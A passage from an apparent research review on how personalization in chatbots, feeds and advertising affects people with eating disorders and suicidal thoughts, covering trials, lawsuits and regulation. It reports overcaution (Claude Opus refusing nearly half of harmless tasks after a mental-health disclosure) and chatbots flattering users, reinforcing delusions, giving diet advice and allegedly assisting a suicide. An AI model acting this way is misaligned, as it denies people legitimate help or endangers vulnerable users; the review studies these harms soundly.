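The benefits and drawbacks appeared in different models. When the user disclosed a condition, DeepSeek and Gemini Flash completed fewer harmful tasks and still refused almost no harmless ones. Claude Opus already completed few harmful tasks, but after the disclosure it refused nearly half of the harmless ones.

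Much of the change came from the plain biography. After Yildirim corrected for the number of comparisons, disclosing a mental health condition had no reliable additional effect on harmful or harmless tasks. The direction of the effect was fairly consistent, though. In a smaller test with three models, disclosing a physical disability or chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect. The models may treat mental illness as a sign of vulnerability, associate it with danger because of stigma, or react to certain words. Yildirim's experiment could not distinguish these explanations.

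The judge in this test did not have the biographies, so it could not have scored the same behaviour differently for different users. But it could not assess whether a refusal was good for the person who received it. A user who gets less help with ordinary tasks after mentioning a mental health condition has a reason not to mention it again. Without that information, the model's advice on food or medication could be less safe.

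### Chatbots designed to help

Studies of chatbots designed for mental health provide evidence about people's symptoms as well as the quality of answers. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau tested Therabot, a generative chatbot based on expert-written dialogues between therapists and patients. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot or join a waiting list. The Therabot group received daily prompts to use the chatbot for four weeks and kept access for another four.

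In all three groups, symptoms fell more with Therabot than on the waiting list after both four and eight weeks. Its users spent just over six hours with it on average and rated their working relationship with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with a human therapist. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that concerns about weight and body image fell by an average of 19% in the group at risk of an eating disorder.

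Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected 13 of the chatbot's inappropriate responses, such as medical advice. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out that participants in the eating disorder group were at risk but did not have an established disorder. The review also describes a pilot of another chatbot in which symptoms eased among 26 adults with eating disorders, but the pilot had no comparison group.

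A waiting list is a weak comparison for a treatment, but it is realistic for many patients. Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's developers, told Dartmouth that the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Still, the comparison can't show whether personalization made Therabot work, because nobody received a version that gave everyone the same replies instead of responding to what each person wrote.

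Chatbots with fixed scripts can help too. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) found that one called ED ESSI reduced eating disorder symptoms in people waiting for treatment. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health* reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,715 teenagers to another chatbot, Topity, or to questionnaires alone, and Topity improved body image.

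In *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, Sharp, Marini and colleagues (2026) studied JEM, a chatbot that needs no login and keeps no record of who its users are. People choose a short exercise from a menu, and each exercise follows the same script for everyone. More than half of the 230 people who completed the main survey used JEM because they thought they might have an eating disorder.

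After an exercise on feeling worthy, average satisfaction with body size rose from 8.9 to 16.8 out of 100 in Australia and from 7.8 to 19.2 in Canada. The ratings were immediate and voluntary, and there was no control group, so some of the change may reflect what users expected to feel. The low starting scores suggest that JEM reached people who were very unhappy with their bodies.

When users type that they want to die, JEM's script changes to direct them to crisis services. It therefore uses a small amount of personal information when that information signals danger. Its scripts make it less flexible than a generative model, but it can't start giving weight-loss advice as Tessa did.

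### Warnings and excuses

These results seem to conflict with the memory tests, in which information about users made models more compliant and sycophantic. Part of the difference comes from the kinds of requests used. Kempermann and colleagues used ordinary questions whose answers were dangerous only for some people, so a fact about the user could reveal a hidden risk. PS-Bench, in which memory raised the rate of harmful responses, used requests that a model should refuse from anyone. Information about the user could reveal little additional risk in those requests, but it could make them seem justified.

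The kind of fact the model has about the user also matters. Suppose a user asks for a very strict diet. The fact that she is recovering from anorexia is a warning that the diet could harm her, while the fact that she is getting married in June makes the request seem reasonable. Both facts make the answer more personal, but they should affect it very differently.

The best evidence that warnings help comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that explicit signs of illness account for most or all of the benefit of a biography. They did not test excuses. Guo and colleagues came closer to doing so by giving users memories about a single theme, and found that harmful responses rose mainly when the theme matched the request.

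The plain biography Yildirim used, which contained neither a warning nor an obvious excuse, made several models slightly safer. This counts against the idea that any personal text weakens a model's safeguards, although the models and tasks differed from those in PS-Bench.

A fact about a user can also be both a warning sign and an apparent excuse for granting a request. Two of Guo and colleagues' themes were depression and illness. A clinician would treat these as reasons for care, but some models may treat them as reasons to give a user what she asks for. The wish to be thinner can likewise be a symptom or an apparent excuse, and a memory system could easily store it without the diagnosis that would reveal the danger. The food noise study grouped warning signs and excuses together as "risky" contexts.

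None of these studies compared a model's answers to the same request with a warning, an excuse, both and neither. That comparison could show whether a warning still protects the user when an excuse comes with it. Users probably often give both in real conversations. For example, a user may mention her relapse and also how she wants her body to look by July.

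## Repeated exposure through feeds, advertisements and long conversations

Most of the experiments described so far tested a single image, message or answer, but a user who tells a chatbot about her relapse and her plans for July will probably return the next day. Over several months, the harm also depends on how often she sees such content and how a system chooses what to show her next. Her own behaviour influences that choice, whether a social media feed is picking from existing posts or a chatbot is writing something new each time.

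Research on feeds goes back further than research on long conversations with chatbots. Much of it does not establish whether harmful content makes people ill or whether people who are already ill attract it.

### How a slight preference can fill a feed

TikTok opens on an endless stream of short videos called the For You page. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026) describes how the system that selects the videos uses deliberate actions such as likes, but also how long users watch, what they replay and how fast they swipe away. A woman who pauses on a dieting video because it upsets her may therefore produce much the same data as one who enjoys it. The system shows both of them more dieting videos, which gives them more chances to pause on one.

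Suppose dieting videos make up 10% of a user's feed, and the system divides each week's videos in proportion to the time she spent watching each kind the week before. If she watches each dieting video twice as long as other videos, their share will rise to 18% after one week, 31% after two and 47% after three. If she watches them only 20% longer, their share will still reach 41% after ten weeks. The share grows in this example even though her tastes never change. Real systems also mix in variety and new topics, but a small difference in attention can still grow into a large difference in exposure. If the videos also make her more preoccupied with dieting, she will watch them for longer and their share will grow faster.

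Users who notice the harm do not always stay away. *Impact Ambivalence* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2023) studied people with eating disorders in South Korea in two rounds, with 23 and 22 participants. In the first round, the researchers avoided mentioning food videos or delivery apps, but 16 of the 23 participants brought them up as connected to their symptoms. Some watched food videos to manage an urge to eat or to support their recovery, but the same videos could set off a binge. Participants described quitting when they noticed the harm and returning when they expected the videos to help.

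### Two explanations for the same correlation

Calorie trackers raised the same question of cause and effect. With a feed, illness can lead people to harmful content, and that content can worsen the illness, so it matters how much each contributes. If the content causes most of the harm, a feed with less of it should reduce symptoms. If illness mostly drives what people watch, changing the feed might remove a sign of the illness without treating it.

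The best way to find out whether feeds affect symptoms would be to assign feeds to people at random. A weaker method is to follow the same people over time and check whether changes in their feeds come before changes in their symptoms.

Tests with fake accounts can isolate the platform's part in the loop, because an invented user can't be ill. *Social Media, Eating Disorders, and Self-Harm Risk* (2026), from NEDA, the charity that offered the chatbot Tessa, describes one such test. In 2022 the Center for Countering Digital Hate opened TikTok accounts for invented 13-year-olds. Accounts with usernames about weight loss received up to 12 times as many self-harm videos as the standard accounts. The figure is rough, because the testers used only a handful of accounts and paused on and liked videos about body image and mental health. Still, it suggests that the platform can produce very unequal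 feeds even when the users' health doesn't differ. The test could not measure how such a feed affects a real teenager.

### What patients' feeds contain

*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok had delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders, most of them with anorexia, and 49 healthy people. The patients' feeds contained 146% more videos about appearance, 142% more about exercise, 335% more about dieting and 4,343% more "toxic" videos that promote eating disorders (quoted in *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*). The last figure, about 44 times as many, is probably so large because such videos are rare in healthy people's feeds. Patients whose feeds leaned further towards these videos also had more severe symptoms.

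Patients were much more likely than healthy people to receive dieting videos, but only slightly more likely to "like" them. *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders* treats the study as going beyond correlation and exposing how algorithms target vulnerable women. But a like is only one of the signals TikTok uses, and patients may have shown their interest by watching for longer, as Griffiths and colleagues also suggest in their review. As in the invented example, a modest difference in attention could produce a large difference in the feed. The study is strong evidence that patients receive more harmful content, but it can't show that the content made them worse.

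In the same data, patients and healthy people used TikTok for about the same amount of time, but patients found it much harder to stop, and they compared their appearance with other people's on TikTok far more often (d = 0.86). These differences may help explain why total use is a poor measure of risk.

Looking for help can also bring harmful videos into a feed. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) examined 250 TikTok posts with recovery hashtags and found that half contained elements that promote eating disorders, such as weight comparisons. The researchers also examined the feeds of 42 patients. Patients who received more recovery videos also received more videos promoting eating disorders, with a correlation of 0.81 after accounting for how much TikTok they watched. The study found no link between recovery videos and the severity of symptoms, but the sample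 was too small to detect a modest one.

A system that groups videos by what holds a person's attention may be unable to tell videos about eating disorders from videos about recovery, since both concern food and bodies. Young people interviewed for *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’* said that after watching one video they received so many similar ones that they found it hard to escape.

Studies that follow people over time have not settled the question of cause. Griffiths and colleagues' review describes one that followed 252 female students for nine weeks. Students with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with videos about restriction, and both disordered eating and engagement increased over time. This is consistent with illness leading to more viewing, but the analysis did not separate changes within each student from differences between students. Another study followed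 229 Belgian girls for about nine months and found no clear effect in either direction, though it was too small to rule one out.

The same review describes experiments in which videos promoting anorexia or dieting made young women less satisfied with their bodies soon after they watched. Another review, *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, includes a meta-analysis that found no significant association between body image and how much people used short-form video. Both results can be true if what people watch matters more than how long they watch.

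### Meta's research on teenagers

Meta has also studied what vulnerable teenagers see on Instagram. Reuters obtained the results in October 2025, and Deccan Chronicle published the Reuters report as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then reviewed a sample of what those teenagers had seen on the platform over three months.

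The 223 who often felt bad saw more of what Meta called "eating disorder adjacent" content, such as prominent displays of body parts and explicit judgements about body types. It made up 10.5% of the content they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. A broader set of troubling content, including posts about suffering and risky behaviour, made up 27% of what they saw, compared with 13.6% for the others.

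Meta's researchers wrote that they could not tell whether this material made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers looked for it. The survey also identified teenagers by how they felt after using Instagram, so the study can't show who was vulnerable beforehand. A girl with no earlier problem could have entered the group because her feed had upset her. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the research for Reuters, thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. A company spokesman said the study showed Meta's commitment to improving its products, and that Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content shown to teenagers since July 2025.

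Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive content the researchers found. The company had built those tools to catch posts that break its rules, and these posts did not break them. A single such post may be harmless to most people, but the concern is that a few users see so many.

### Advertisements that outlast the interest

An advertisement can keep appearing after a user has changed her mind, whereas a feed changes as her attention moves. In *The Distressing Ads That Persist*, Gak, Olojo and Salehi (2022) interviewed 21 adults about weight-loss advertisements. The participants had histories of dieting, body stigma or disordered eating, and came mainly from Reddit groups devoted to intuitive eating, which teaches people to eat according to hunger and fullness instead of diet rules.

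Participants said that the advertisements reinforced low self-esteem and brought back old habits. Some received them because they had looked at material on intuitive eating, which the targeting system apparently could not distinguish from material on losing weight. Gak and colleagues identify three sources of harm: personal data that persist after the user has changed, crude measures of what is relevant to her, and designs that encourage her to respond. The first closely resembles the problem of a chatbot that stores a user's old goal. Gak and colleagues also describe people who recognized the advertisements as harmful and found ways to resist them.

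Gak and colleagues state that they do not regard the advertisements as a cause of disordered eating, and their interviews could not have established causation. They chose communities whose members were already discussing the harm of such advertisements, because people often fail to notice small, repeated harms. The participants were therefore informed about the problem, but the interviews do not show how common the experience is.

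The British eating disorder charity Beat surveyed 182 people for *Recovery in a disordered world*, and 64% felt that harmful advertisements had targeted them personally. Many said that advertising helped to keep their illness going or made recovery harder, but that it would be too simple to say it caused the illness. A smaller group gave it a more direct role, including one person who said their eating disorder had "spiraled" after they bought diet pills from a pop-up advertisement.

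Some of these people may have been wrong about why they saw an advertisement, since companies advertise weight-loss products to almost everyone. But Gak and colleagues cite experiments in which Facebook's delivery system strongly influenced who saw an advertisement, even when the advertiser kept the target audience and budget the same. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) found that this skew also affects real advertisements that users consider problematic. An advertiser could therefore reach people with eating disorders more often than other people without targeting them.

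### More time, or different content

NEDA's 2026 survey had 2,670 responses, 2,344 of them from people with experience of an eating disorder and the rest from professionals and carers. Only 1,164 people finished it. NEDA reports that 82% of those with an eating disorder had engaged in disordered eating after seeing content about bodies on social media, but elsewhere the same figure covers disordered thoughts as well as behaviour. Anyone with relevant experience could take part, and people hurt by social media had the most reason to do so. The 82% is therefore a poor estimate for patients in general.

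In NEDA's sample, people who said social media had triggered their eating disorder spent almost the same time online as those who said it had not. But they were twice as likely to find content about bodies hard to avoid, and more than four times as likely to have joined a private group for dieting or thinspiration. NEDA's main conclusion from this comparison is that platforms should change what they show people, not just limit their time. A proposed legal settlement would instead limit users under 18 to two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined, unless a parent approves a change, according to AARP's *Proposed $18 Billion Meta Settlement Gives Families More Control*.

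The private groups complicate NEDA's conclusion. People choose to join these groups, and a better feed would not stop them. The groups are therefore some of the survey's best evidence that people who are unwell look for harmful content.

Posting about self-harm did rise with time on social media. The share of respondents who had posted about it was 2% among those who used social media for less than an hour a day and 44% among those who used it for more than six. NEDA calls this a dose-response curve, which implies that time online contributes to self-harm, but someone in crisis may also spend more time online because they can't sleep or have stopped seeing friends.

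### When the next exposure is a reply

A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, much of which the user wrote. After several hours, even a chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations may be drawing on thousands of words about the user's worries, friends and opinion of themselves. A long conversation is therefore usually highly personalized, so when something goes wrong, it is hard to tell whether length or personalization is responsible. Length can also have its own effects. In Jain and colleagues' study of real students' chat histories, even unrelated conversations made some models more sycophantic.

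*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány et al., 2025) describes how such a conversation could worsen a mental illness. Its title uses the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. Chatbots tend to agree with users and adapt to them, while people tend to look for support for what they already believe. Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues are plotting against him. He describes a strange remark, the chatbot treats his suspicion as reasonable, and he returns with more confidence and more examples. The chatbot then has more apparent evidence to agree with. A friend might interrupt this by getting bored or objecting, but an isolated person may have nobody else to ask. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper does not estimate how often it occurs.

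Something similar may happen with eating disorders. Winecoff and Klyman describe a ten-day field study of a chatbot for managing them. Participants valued having somewhere to talk without judgement and trusted the chatbot highly. But it sometimes repeated or strengthened harmful ideas, for example by focusing on weight or supporting a diet. The account does not compare it with a chatbot that forgot each conversation, so the harm may have come from the chatbot simply agreeing with users rather than from remembering what they had said.

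### Suicidal thoughts and the courts

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that it encouraged and assisted his suicide. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but no one intervened. These are one side's claims, and plaintiffs select the passages that support their case.

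The complaint blames several features of ChatGPT together, including a memory that accumulated intimate details, a humanlike manner, a tendency to agree, prompts to keep talking and constant availability. Memory is the clearest form of personalization among them, but the complaint cannot show how the conversations would have gone without it. If the claim about the flagged messages is accurate, OpenAI also had information it could have used to protect him. Part of the failure would then be using his history to continue the conversation but not to interrupt it.

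OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 reply to the court. It argued that Raine had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had got around its safety measures in breach of its terms. The dispute raises the same question as the research on feeds, because his parents say the system harmed him and OpenAI says he was already ill when he began using it. Both could be partly right, since a bad answer can do the most harm to someone who is already suicidal.

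In *Helping people when they need it most*, published on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation goes on. This weakening would affect even users whose long conversations contained nothing personal, though a person in crisis would probably share something personal in a long conversation.

Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has built protections for young users that many competitors lack, including parental controls and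 reminders to take breaks. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT with stricter safeguards for teenagers.

As reported, these allegations concern agreement and trust more than memory. An earlier investigation by a coalition of 42 states, which subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026, looked at memory more directly. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) lists memory of past chats among the features under scrutiny, along with ChatGPT's agreeable tone and its methods of keeping users engaged. The subpoena does not establish harm, but it could produce internal records that researchers have never seen.

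### Delusional beliefs

Lawsuits also blame chatbots for delusions. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* mentions a Connecticut lawsuit that attributes a murder and suicide to delusions that AI allegedly caused. Most of the other evidence comes from individual cases.

Morrin and colleagues (2025) discuss such cases, mostly from news reports, in *Delusions by design?*. Some people came to believe they had made a spiritual discovery or had a special mission, others that the chatbot was conscious or divine, and others that it loved them. Several had begun with practical tasks and moved gradually to personal or philosophical questions. News reports tend to cover dramatic cases and often include little about a person's earlier health, so they can't show whether a chatbot started a psychotic episode or only supplied its subject matter. People have long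 had delusions about radios, televisions and the internet, but unlike a radio or television, a chatbot can give a person reasons to believe the delusion.

In these cases, the effect of the chatbot's agreement is easier to see than the effect of personalization. A false belief can grow without a stored profile if the chatbot accepts each new step. Memory could still make the belief last longer. Without it, a person who starts a new conversation the next morning might meet a chatbot that has no record of his mission and questions it. If the chatbot mentions something he has forgotten telling it, he could also take that as proof that it can read his mind. Morrin and colleagues also propose a protective form of personalization, in which a patient who is well writes instructions with a clinician for how the chatbot should respond if warning signs return.

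Anthropic has published some of the best evidence on how common harmful conversations are. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used automated methods to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for potential disempowerment. A conversation had this potential if it could leave a person with distorted beliefs, with value judgements that are not really her own, or acting against her values. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, and less often for the other two kinds. The risk was higher when the user seemed vulnerable. Users also tended to rate conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than others, so training models on user ratings could make the problem worse.

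A rate of 1 in 1,300 is low for any one conversation, but people who talk to a chatbot every day have hundreds of conversations a year, and a vulnerable person's risk may be far above average. The study measured the potential for harm, not what happened to people afterwards. It also examined conversations one at a time, so it couldn't show whether a belief had grown over several weeks or whether the chatbot's memory had contributed.

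### Following people, and simulations of people, over time

A trial by MIT and OpenAI shows how hard it is to study repeated use, even with random assignment. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Neither assignment consistently affected loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. People who used the chatbot more had worse results on these measures, but they had chosen how much to use it rather than being randomly assigned an amount.

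Fang and colleagues did not randomly assign how much people used the chatbot, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. The assigned topics provide a little more evidence about personalization. People assigned personal topics told the chatbot more about themselves, and this did not clearly harm the average adult within a month. But the researchers did not compare a chatbot that used this information with one that ignored it. Akbulut and colleagues made that comparison in their five-day trial of conversations about relationships, and most of the changes came from repetition. Neither trial provides much evidence about people in a suicidal crisis.

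Researchers can't ethically put people through such a crisis, so Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) simulated it in *Remembering Is Not Enough*. They based simulated users on chatbot histories donated by 22 people and ran 14,256 simulations, each with 60 conversations between a user and an assistant with memory. In two-thirds of the simulations, halfway through, the user had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. In half of those, the user later returned to the subject.

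The researchers worked with clinicians to define when advice comes too early or too late. For example, it is premature to urge a person to plan her long-term care while she is still overwhelmed, and late to offer only breathing exercises to someone who has asked for a plan. In conversations about the crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's advice was premature, compared with 2.3% in similar calm stretches of the same simulations. Premature advice was most common when a user came back to the crisis but was stuck in her recovery, at 18.4%, compared with 10.1% for a user who was recovering steadily.

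The clinicians considered something the assistant said unproductive in only 1.8% of sessions. It more often left out support they expected, usually a follow-up question or a plan for what to do next. The table shows how often this happened.

| Type of crisis | User never mentions it again | User returns to it |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 59.3% | 30.8% |
| Self-harm | 61.4% | 38.3% |
| Anxiety | 82.7% | 66.8% |

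Omissions were less common when the user brought the crisis up again herself. Having the crisis in memory was evidently not enough for the assistant to give the expected support. But the assistant had memory in every simulation, so the study can't show whether memory improved or worsened its responses. The users were simulated and the assistant was a single open-weight model, Gemma 4, so the rates may not apply to the largest commercial chatbots. Min and colleagues did not measure anyone's wellbeing, and they present their results as a test of the assistant, not of how people recover.

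They also warn against concluding that an assistant should always follow up. An unprompted question about last month's crisis might catch a relapse early, but it might also upset a user who had decided to talk about something else and may not have realized that the assistant still remembered the crisis.

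## Existing rules that are stricter for personalized content

Long before chatbots existed, lawmakers and companies in advertising, finance and medicine often set stricter rules for personalized content than for content that is the same for everyone. Advertising rules mostly stop companies from using sensitive information about a person, while financial rules require an adviser to collect more of it before recommending anything. Tests of chatbots give some support to both approaches, because a stored memory could make a harmful request look justified and a disclosed illness could make an answer safer.

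### Advertising

Article 26(3) of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has fully applied since February 2024, bans online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses special categories of personal data. These categories include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Profiling means automatically processing someone's personal data to evaluate them, for instance to predict what they will buy. A platform may still put an advertisement for diet pills beside an article about dieting, because that choice depends on the article. But it is not allowed to select the advertisement for a user on the basis that their profile records an eating disorder.

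EU data protection law often lets a company process health data if the person explicitly agrees, but according to Pinsent Masons' *‘Rigid’ guidelines impact online platform advertising*, the European Data Protection Board considers that the DSA's ban applies even then. This matters for people with eating disorders, who may sincerely want the advertisements that harm them.

What counts as health data is less clear. A recorded diagnosis counts, and in 2024 the EU's highest court held that ordering a pharmacy-only medicine also reveals health data, even if it needs no prescription. A record that someone watches dieting videos to the end or wants to be thinner by July may not count, although a platform could use it to choose much the same advertisements as it would from a diagnosis.

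Article 28(2) is simpler and stricter. If a platform is reasonably certain that a user is a minor, it may not show her advertisements based on profiling that uses any of her personal data, sensitive or not. However, the Act (reproduced by EdLaw) does not require platforms to process more personal data to find out who is a minor. This protects privacy, but it may leave a 15-year-old who gave a false date of birth unprotected.

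Google's *Restricted targeting in Personalized advertising* bans personalized advertisements to users under 18. For adults, the restrictions depend on the product and on who selected the audience. Advertisers in a "sensitive interest category" can't upload a list of customers, target people who visited their website or ask Google to find similar people. They can still use Google's ready-made audiences, which Google says it builds without sensitive information. Google also forbids advertisers from using their own data to target a very small group, a rare direct limit on the degree of personalization.

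Google has 21 sensitive ad categories, according to PPC Land's *Google tightens Demand Gen and Discovery ad serving for sensitive categories* (2026). One is health, which covers mental health conditions, counselling for them and cosmetic surgery, according to Google's *Health in personalized advertising*. Its examples don't include diets or weight loss. An eating disorder clinic therefore can't use visits to its website to target ads, but a diet app might be able to.

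The diet app could still fall into another category, "imposing negativity". An earlier version of Google's *Personalized advertising* rules lists body shaming as an example, as well as suggesting that something bad will happen to users who don't act. In 2022 Google also began letting users ask for fewer weight-loss advertisements, though Search Engine Journal noted that the setting might not block all of them.

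Meta's *Privacy Violations and Personal Attributes* policy bans advertisements that state or imply something about the viewer's physical or mental health. An advertiser may write "Bulimia counseling available" but not "Do you have diabetes?" The rule applies even if the advertiser has no data about the viewer. However, viewers can still infer a label from being targeted. In Summers and colleagues' experiments, people changed how they saw themselves simply because they knew an advertiser had selected them.

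Meta's *Health and Wellness* policy restricts advertisements for weight-loss products and cosmetic procedures to adults. It also bans close-ups of someone pinching their fat and statements that attack a person's appearance. But the age limit exempts fitness services and digital editing apps, so this policy would let an app that slims users' photos advertise to a 14-year-old. TikTok's *Weight Management and Body Image* (2025) similarly limits weight-loss claims to adults but allows advertisements for gyms and fitness apps.

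Meta's rules have also become narrower. The policy's change log shows that an earlier version banned any attempt to generate "negative self-perception" to sell diet or health products. The current version drops this wording, though Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* still describes such a ban. An advertisement that makes a viewer feel bad about her body without insulting it breaks the rule as the *Introduction* describes it, but may not break the current policy.

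### Finance

EU investment law separates personal recommendations from general information. A recommendation is personal if it concerns a specific step, such as buying a certain fund, and the firm either presents it as suitable for a particular person or bases it on her circumstances. A recommendation that the firm issues only to the public does not count. An adviser who tells a client that a fund would suit her is therefore making a personal recommendation, while a newspaper column that recommends the fund to all its readers is not.

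Either of the first two conditions is enough, so the definition includes advice that only looks personal. Smokers in Webb's study made more progress with a booklet that seemed to be written for them, although its advice was general. An investment firm that presented general advice this way would have to meet the stricter standard, however little it knew about the client.

That standard is a suitability assessment. The firm has to ask about the client's knowledge and experience, her finances (including how much she could afford to lose) and her goals. It must not recommend anything if it can't get this information or if nothing it offers would suit her. These duties apply whether the client asked for advice or the firm approached her. Her goal is only one of the things the firm must consider, whereas chatbots that wrote diet plans usually treated the user's goal as settled.

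Such advice is expensive to provide, and many people go without it. The UK kept a similar distinction after leaving the EU. Its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) estimates in *PS25/22* (2025) that existing services do not adequately serve about 23 million people. On 6 April 2026, the UK introduced a middle tier called targeted support, in which a firm makes suggestions designed for a group of people with common characteristics. For example, a pension company might suggest higher contributions to all customers in their forties who have saved little.

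The UK government's *Targeted Support Consultation Response* (2025) explains that these suggestions would have counted as personal recommendations under the old rules, so the government made them a separate regulated activity. Firms need permission to offer them and must explain the service's limits alongside each suggestion. Telling someone to consider a general type of savings account remains guidance, which needs no permission.

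Firms offering targeted support do not have to assess each customer individually. But according to a legal summary on Mondaq, they should not make a suggestion if they know, or reasonably ought to know, something that indicates it may be unsuitable. A pension company, for example, could not ignore a customer's letter saying that she was about to lose her home. A similar rule for chatbots would make it harder for a company to store a user's diagnosis and then give her the same diet plan as everyone else.

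EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, but that tools built specifically for financial advice would probably fall within it. The same recommendation to the same person could therefore be regulated or unregulated depending on which product gives it.

The FCA's Mills Review, published in July 2026, identified this problem. Mills said that a chatbot's personal recommendations could blur the boundary, and that continuous and adaptive ones may start to look like regulated advice, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The review recommended that the FCA study general-purpose models within three to six months and then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government for new powers or leave things as they are, according to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course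 for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). It did not propose extending the rules immediately.

In October the FCA asked AI companies for clear disclaimers. Sara Woodroffe, its head of consumer investments, said the FCA would not advocate new legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

### Medicine

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device. Under its policy, a program counts as a device if it analyses a particular patient's data and gives that patient a diagnosis or treatment recommendation. An app that uses a patient's glucose readings to recommend an insulin dose therefore counts as a device, unlike a web page about diabetes.

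In 2016, Congress created an exception for software that gives recommendations to health professionals who can check the reasons for themselves. This exception does not cover software that gives the same recommendations directly to patients, who are less able to spot a mistake. Another exception covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease.

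The second exception matters most for eating disorders. The FDA's 2019 guidance on wellness products classed weight management as a wellness purpose and the treatment of eating disorders such as anorexia as a medical one. The agency mainly considers what the maker intends the product to do, which it judges from advertising and other evidence. A company that sold a chatbot like Therabot to treat eating disorders would probably have to meet the FDA's requirements. The maker of a general assistant that writes a weight-loss plan for someone with anorexia probably would not, even if the plan is as personalized as the chatbot's treatment and much more dangerous.

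### Laws on AI systems

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act seems to fit harmful personalization closely. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability and so distort her behaviour in a harmful way. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies whether or not the company meant to cause harm, and according to the Act's introductory text, harm can accumulate over time.

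The ban has four thresholds:

1. The vulnerability must come from age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation.
2. The system must exploit it.
3. This must materially distort the person's behaviour, as either the aim or the effect.
4. The distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

A teenager meets the first threshold because of her age. An adult with long-standing anorexia may meet it because the Act's concept of disability includes long-term mental impairments. Someone in the first weeks of an eating disorder or in a brief suicidal crisis might not meet it, although she could be in as much danger.

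The second and third are harder to meet. A chatbot that writes strict diet plans for anyone who asks may harm vulnerable users without exploiting anything about them. Personalization would strengthen the case if company records showed that the chatbot had used a girl's complaints about her body to keep her interested in a diet. But the company could answer that she already wanted to lose weight, so the chatbot had not distorted her behaviour. Persuasion experiments have the same limitation, because they barely detect the effect of a message that only strengthens what someone already believes.

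American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. That definition may well include general assistants, though the law exempts customer service bots and some others. Operators must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind her at least every three hours that she should take a break and that it is not human. People injured by a violation can sue.

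New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, comes closer to regulating memory because it defines them as systems that simulate a human relationship partly by retaining information from earlier sessions to personalize the conversation. It requires operators to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and self-harm, but does not limit what the chatbot may remember. Neither state's law specifically covers eating disorders.

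Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required many services to protect children from content that encourages eating disorders or gives instructions for them. The duty depends on the content and on whether children are likely to use the service, so it treats personalized and generic posts the same. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for search engines and for services where users share content with each other. A chatbot that offers search or lets users share content can fall under it, but the original Act did not clearly cover private conversations with a chatbot that does neither.

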